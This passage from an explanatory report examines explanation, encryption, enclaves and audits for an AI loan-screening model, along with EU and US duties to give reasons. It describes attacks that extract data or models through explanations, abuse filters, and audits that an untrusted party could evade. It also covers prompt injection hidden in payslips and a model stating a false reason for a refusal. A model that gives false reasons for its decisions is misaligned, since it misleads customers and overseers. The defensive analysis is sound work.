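A proof of inference has the same limit, since it could show that the promised model wrote the refusal letter but not that the reason in it is true. A proof of the bank's deletion test may therefore be more useful to the customer than any other. The provider would prove two runs under the same commitment, one with the full file and one without the clinic payments, using the most likely token each time so that chance played no part. If the model recommended refusal in the first run and approval in the second, a regulator could confirm, without trusting the bank or the provider, that the payments made the difference. Proving two runs of this length with Sable would take about five minutes, provided the model is open and the bank uses the whole-number version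 for its real decisions.

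## Where explanation and encryption conflict, and how they can be combined

Proof that the clinic payments caused the refusal would also reveal those payments to anyone who saw it. Encrypting the prompts keeps them private, but it also hides them from the people who look for misuse.

### What explanations give away

Giving only scores and leaving out the facts doesn't always protect the customer. Suppose a simple formula awards 0.02 points per euro of monthly income, and the average applicant earns €2,500. Measured against that average, the Shapley share of income is 0.02 × (income − 2,500), so a report showing −8 points for income reveals that the customer earns €2,100. An outsider could work out the formula by applying twice. If an income of €2,000 scores −10 and one of €3,000 scores +10, each euro is worth 0.02 points and the average income is €2,500.

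*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Luo and colleagues sent their own inputs to Google, Microsoft and IBM services to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values. They could then use other people's explanation reports to reconstruct those people's inputs, even if those people were not in the training data. In another, researchers inferred race or sex from explanations of models that had never received those attributes, which was possible because other facts in the records were correlated with them. The bank should therefore protect a table of scores as carefully as the payslips.

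Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data, which is sensitive if, for example, the data came from a hospital. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested an attack that uses gradient scores. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples usually have little effect on the model's output, and their gradients are close to zero. The attack therefore classifies a record as training data if its scores vary little. It worked on shopping records and Texas hospital records, where the models were far more accurate on training data than on new data (98% versus 52% for the hospital records). It did no better than chance on census and diabetes records, where that gap was three points or less, and it also failed on images.

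Explanations that identify influential training examples were much worse for privacy. For some kinds of data, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set from these explanations, and records of minorities were at particular risk.

The third thing at risk is the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) notes that the gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole formula. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units acts like a different linear formula in each region of its inputs. An attacker can move along a line through the input space, find the points where the gradient jumps, and recover one hidden unit from each jump. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels.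 Counterfactual explanations also help attackers, because a statement like "we would have approved your loan if you earned €400 more" marks a point on the decision boundary. With 1,000 counterfactual queries, one attack produced a copy that matched 93% of a model's decisions on census data.

None of these figures applies to the loan model. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question, and Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on text or language models. The closest evidence comes from Nikolaou and colleagues, who recovered prompts from activations. Their result suggests that a provider shouldn't release raw activations as an explanation.

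### What it costs to blur an explanation

The obvious defence is to add random noise to the Shapley shares. In the earlier example, these were 0.275 for the low income and 0.425 for the missed payment. If the bank added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each share, the letter would list the wrong fact as the more important one about one time in seven. The bank should release only one noisy version per file, because an attacker who could request 100 could average them and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01.

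In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) did better by matching the defence to the leak. They tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and combined calibrated noise with clipping, which limits extreme scores, and masking, which hides some scores. This cut leakage about which images were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their measured usefulness on average. These defences may not work against other attacks, such as model copying. In a different study, a simple perturbation of the explanations lowered the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

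Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding enough noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. An explanation computed only from such a model can't weaken the guarantee. But Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments in which practical settings made both the predictions and the explanations substantially worse. The guarantee also covers only the training records, so it wouldn't protect the customer's income in the example above.

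Withholding explanations altogether isn't a complete defence either, because an attacker who can query the model can run LIME or SHAP on its answers and use those results instead.

### Reasoning text that only the provider can read

Providers do withhold one kind of explanation, the raw chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered interfaces that could return reasoning in encrypted blocks. The bank's software can't read these blocks, but it can send them back with its next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The provider holds the key, so this encryption protects the provider's text from the bank, the reverse of what the methods in the previous sections do.

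The commercial reason for hiding a model's reasoning from users is that rivals could train their own models on it. DeepSeek showed how useful such text is by training smaller models on the output of its own R1. Safety is another reason, because the reasoning may contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI also argued that a model should be free to write its reasoning without being trained to make it presentable, so that monitors can learn from it, and that users shouldn't see this unpolished text directly.

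This deprives users of evidence, since a chain can include reasons that the final answer omits, as Young found. A summary is also newly generated text, so it may leave out the clinic payments even if the chain includes them.

Security professionals have long objected to this kind of secrecy. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the objection to AI in general. They accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but argue that relying on secrecy gives designers a false sense of safety and prevents outsiders from finding faults. This argument is weaker against hiding a chain for commercial reasons than against hiding it because it might look bad, since a chain that rivals can train on is valuable in itself, like the weights.

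Hall and colleagues also describe how security researchers tell the developer about a dangerous flaw first and publish it after a delay. Providers could similarly disclose reasoning in stages, giving an independent auditor the full chain while the bank gets only a summary.

### Watching for abuse without reading prompts

Under FHE, a provider can still run a filter, but it can't read the verdict. A linear probe is easy to compute because it mostly multiplies encrypted activations by known weights. The score that comes out is encrypted with the bank's key. The provider could nevertheless block an answer without knowing that it had done so. If $y$ is the encrypted answer and $f$ the encrypted verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, it returns

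$$y(1-f)$$

which decrypts to zero whenever the filter objects. Turning a score into a clean 0 or 1 takes extra levels of multiplication. A more serious weakness is that the provider never learns who is attacking. Breaking a filter can take many attempts, and a provider that can't see the failed ones can't suspend the account that makes them.

A filter inside an enclave can read the text, so the dispute is over what information may leave the enclave. Privacy advocates such as Portnoy and Klosowski already doubt that enclaves protect messages well enough, and they would have another reason for doubt if enclaves could report users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want data owners to be able to verify that their data "is not saved, copied or logged in a way that allows subsequent access". Their design includes no abuse monitoring. Yet Anthropic also screens conversations for help with weapons, and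 this screening works best if someone can investigate the alarms and link requests to one another.

| What leaves the enclave | What the provider can do | What a false alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Block the answer | Nothing |
| A daily count of alarms | Notice a wave of attacks | Almost nothing |
| The account number | Suspend repeat offenders | That one of the bank's requests set off the filter |
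| The flagged text | Investigate | The customer's whole file |

Even the account number can reveal too much, because if the provider secretly built a filter that responds to clinic payments, each alarm would identify a file that contains them. The attestation therefore has to cover the filter as well as the model, and an independent auditor has to examine the filter. The auditor should do this in confidence, since publishing the filter would let attackers practise against it.

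A daily count is probably enough for the bank, which sends loan applications from a known system. The case for releasing account numbers is much stronger for a public chatbot that could help someone build a weapon.

### Explaining a decision on protected data

Deletion tests need no new cryptography under FHE. The bank deletes some sentences, encrypts the shorter file and sends it like any other request. It should pad all versions to the same length. But 32 runs of Themis would take over three hours for a 128-token text, and more than six days for a typical request of 5,850 tokens. Integrated gradients would also need encrypted backward passes.

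An enclave can run the same tests at nearly normal speed, but enclaves are designed to block the access that researchers use to study a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters so that nobody can observe the computation. An engineer can't attach a new probe to a running enclave, so the provider has to include each probe or explainer in the program beforehand, and every addition gives the bank more code to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention interpretability research as a possible use of confidential computing but leave it outside their design.

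### Audits that prove their own results

An auditor testing a model must usually either see its weights or trust the provider to run the tests honestly. The provider could cheat if it saw the test questions in advance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by having each side encrypt its material for an enclave. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the provider's model and releases a single result. It also signs a statement binding the result to hashes of the model, the code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a log. When a user later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that it has loaded the audited model and signs a record linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

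The paper's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 412-token letter would take nearly four minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the figure for the ordinary processor, and by these prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much. Doing without a GPU multiplies the cost by about 22, and the enclave multiplies it by a further 2.2.

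The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, which also ran with a different context size. The protocol lets a provider prove that the audited model is a compressed copy of the one it serves, but the copy can behave differently, so the bank should insist on an audit of the exact model that will handle its loans.

### One design for the loan service

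The provider can combine these parts in a GPU enclave on machines it rents from a separate cloud company. The following design is an untested sketch.

Before any customer applies, the bank and the auditor read the enclave's source code and compile it themselves to confirm its hash. The provider stores the weights encrypted and runs the key server on its own premises. The server releases the key only to an enclave whose attestation shows the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cloud company running the key server could bypass this rule. The server must also refuse old versions of the program with known faults, or an attacker could run one to get the key.

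The auditor then runs 500 pairs of loan files that differ only in whether they contain clinic payments. If the payments reverse 1% of decisions, the audit has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such case. The result goes into the public log.

When the customer applies, the bank checks the attestation and encrypts her file for the enclave. Inside, a detector looks for planted instructions and the model makes its recommendation. If the model recommends refusal, the enclave tests the stated reason by rerunning the model once with that fact changed and once with the clinic payments deleted. In her case, deleting the payments would change the outcome, so the bank would stop the letter and have a loan officer decide. A full attribution with 32 runs would process about 30 times as many tokens as the original request, so the bank might reserve it for appeals.

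| Party | Key it holds | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | None | The decision, a tested reason and a signed record |
| Bank | Session key and the key to its stored case files | The recommendation, test results and attestation |
| Provider | Key to the weights | Token counts for billing and a daily count of alarms |
| Cloud company | None | Ciphertext, message sizes and timing |
| Auditor | Keys to its test files and to the chains of thought | The audit result and any cases it selects |

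The enclave encrypts each chain of thought with the auditor's public key, and the bank stores it with the case. This keeps the reasoning from competitors without making the provider the only party that can read it. The signed record should contain a hash of the file combined with a random number, to prevent anyone from guessing the file's contents from the hash. The customer gets the number, and if the bank also gives her a copy of the file, she can check that it is the one the model received.

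Everyone still has to trust the chip makers' signing keys and the cloud company's physical security, since physical attacks have defeated current enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that forging a result would require breaking every enclave. But each enclave also holds the secret weights and test files, so breaking any one would expose both. Zero-knowledge proofs like those in ExpProof could remove the need to trust the chips, though not yet for a model of this size.

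The customer also depends on the auditor, who chose the test files and can read the reasoning. She depends on the bank too, because the enclave can prove what the model recommended but not why the loan officer followed or overruled it.

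## Legal duties to explain decisions and protect data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the customer a right to an explanation of some automated decisions and requires the bank to keep her account history secure. A newer EU law, the AI Act, adds duties for credit assessment, though the EU has postponed most of them.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human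 intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data, must answer. Here the controller is the bank. The provider would normally be a processor, which handles the data on the bank's behalf.

The decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs the letter. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that in a 2023 judgment about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. That test would probably cover an officer who signs whatever the model drafts, but probably not one who rereads each file and often overrules the model. The cases in between are unsettled.

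The clinic payments may be a bigger legal problem than the false reason in the letter. Article 22(4) forbids automated decisions based on certain sensitive data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In October 2024, the Court of Justice held that even an online order for non-prescription medicine is health data. If clinic payments are also health data and the customer never consented to this use, the refusal itself was probably unlawful.

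### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The leading case on what companies must tell people about automated credit decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But that score suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

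An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. CK received no further information and went to a court in Vienna to enforce the decision. That court's expert wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that count as the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

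The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in those data would have changed the result.

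The Court's phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring faithfulness, although the Court didn't use that word. This requirement would rule out the letter's claim about income, and the requirement that the explanation be concise would rule out a printout of activations. The Court's example of an acceptable explanation resembles the bank's deletion test. The bank could write: "We would have approved your loan without the payments to the clinic. A salary one fifth higher would not have changed our decision."

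However, CK's score came from a calculation that presumably gives the same result each time, whereas the loan model draws its words at random. If the model rejects the full file in 73% of runs and the file without clinic payments in 20%, an honest explanation would have to mention the role of chance. The judgment doesn't address this.

Lawyers have emphasised different parts of the judgment. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as requiring "detailed information on the data and formulas". CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) is subtitled "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". CMS is closer to the text on what the customer must receive, though a company that refuses to disclose a formula may still have to give it to an authority or a court.

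The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

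In the loan case, the disputed information might be the model's weights, or a training document about another person that influenced the refusal. The bank can't hand over weights it doesn't have, but Article 58 lets the authority demand information from the provider too. The authority may need that information years later. The judgment in CK's case came more than five years after the Austrian court's first finding, and in that time a provider would probably have replaced the loan model several times.

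The Court did not directly decide whether a customer can get a copy of a stored chain of thought. It treated a company-generated credit profile as personal data that the person can access. A chain of thought that assesses the customer's finances could arguably count too, so she might be entitled to a copy. If the bank had encrypted the chain of thought so that only an auditor could read it, as in the loan service design, the bank would need the auditor's help to answer her request.

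### The AI Act and what the EU postponed

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider develops or commissions it and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into its own loan-screening system could be both. The company that trained the model is usually called the "provider", but it would then have fewer of the duties for high-risk systems than that name suggests.

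Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to activeMind.legal's copy of the text, *Article 13*, the system must also come with clear and complete instructions for use. These must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose model can't supply such information may have little to describe.

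Article 86 of the AI Act, whose current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* on a European Commission website, applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help a customer whose loan officer made a real choice after reading the model's recommendation.

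Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its security duties include measures against manipulated training data, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make a model fail. An instruction hidden in a payslip fits the last category fairly well.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed the dates:

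| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22: explanation and safeguards | Bank | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 32: security | Bank and model provider | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 13: information for deployers | Provider of the loan system | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 15: accuracy and cybersecurity | Provider of the loan system | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
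| AI Act Article 86: explanation for the person affected | Bank, as deployer | 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect |

The Omnibus leaves doubt about when Article 86 begins to apply in practice. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and kept the Act's general start date. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The bank could argue that its system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. The customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit assessment, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted to delay it.

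Under another amendment, to Article 111, the Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if the systems' designs change significantly afterward. Read literally, this also exempts the bank from Article 86. But a hosted service could lose the exemption quickly, because replacing its underlying model might count as a significant change. No court appears to have ruled on these interpretations. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted that the Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft in August.

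Even when it applies, Article 86 covers only what other EU law doesn't already provide. AlgoSoc published an opinion that the article's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard carries over to Article 86, since both concern a right to an explanation and require it to be meaningful. BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. The comparison with Dun & Bradstreet is reasonable, but Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, and a court might find that less demanding than explaining "the procedure and principles actually applied".

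For consumer loans, the more specific Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 may matter more than either law. EU countries must apply their new national rules under it from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express her view and request a review by a person. The directive also bars lenders from using health data and other sensitive categories of data in the assessment, which would make using the clinic payments very hard to defend.

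### Encryption and the duty of security

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to adopt security measures appropriate to the risk. It lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as possible measures. Companies have to consider the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing, so the article doesn't require encryption in every case or specify a type.

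TLS and encrypted disks might be enough for a restaurant booking, but not for a year of bank transactions that the provider's staff could read while the model is running. Cost is a good reason not to require FHE today, but a weaker reason to do without an enclave, which slows a small model only slightly. Article 32 mentions neither FHE nor enclaves, so a regulator would have to judge whether the bank's choice was appropriate.

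Encryption may also spare the bank from having to notify each customer after a data breach, if the stolen data are unintelligible to anyone without the key. It is less clear whether a provider that sees only ciphertext handles personal data at all. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. A provider using FHE might rely on that reasoning, but the judgment wasn't about encrypted computation.

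Security duties also apply to the bank's own tests, since checking for unfair treatment of people with clinic payments may involve health data. Under the Omnibus, deployers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. The bank can avoid most use of real health data by testing with invented files.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

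US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, lenders must generally notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

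For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons for a denial. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for payment history. If applicants who barely passed averaged 42 and 28, she is 12 points short on income and 8 on payment history, so income is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 35 and 30, she is 5 and 10 points short, so payment history is the main reason. Both comparisons are acceptable, but they would lead her to try to improve different factors first. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline.

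The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2022 and 2023 circulars that using complex algorithms doesn't excuse lenders from these duties. A lender also can't choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so any circular may be temporary. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the letter's false claim about income would be a problem under both.

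### Which tool could meet which duty

| Tool | Where it may help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores and deletion tests | Explanations under the GDPR and Article 86, and principal reasons in the US | Scores need translating into plain language, and methods can disagree |
| A reason the model writes | Clear wording for the customer | It may be false, so the bank has to test it first |
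| An internal trace | Evidence for an authority about how the clinic payments affected the result | It is incomplete, too long for the customer and usually unavailable to the bank |
| Attestation | Evidence of security and of which software handled the file | It doesn't give a reason, and it depends on the hardware |
| Encryption | Article 32, and protection against attacks on confidentiality | It explains nothing, and ordinary encryption ends at the provider's server |
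| A zero-knowledge proof | Showing an authority that the committed model gave a certain result | It doesn't show that the written reason is true |

The best letter to the customer combines the result of a deletion test with plain wording, which a model can draft. The bank can run the test without the provider's secrets, and the result is the kind of what-if statement that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested. Attribution scores alone are a poor substitute because they don't reliably show how a change in the customer's income would have affected the decision.

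The other tools are more useful when an authority investigates. The judgment doesn't settle how CK could confirm that a company had described its procedure truthfully, and a zero-knowledge proof of the bank's deletion test would partly answer that question. But the proof probably couldn't replace the disclosure of disputed trade secrets, because the Court wants the authority to weigh the interests with full knowledge of the facts, and the proof would hide most of those facts. A provider could instead let the authority examine the model weights inside an enclave, if the authority accepts that as disclosure.
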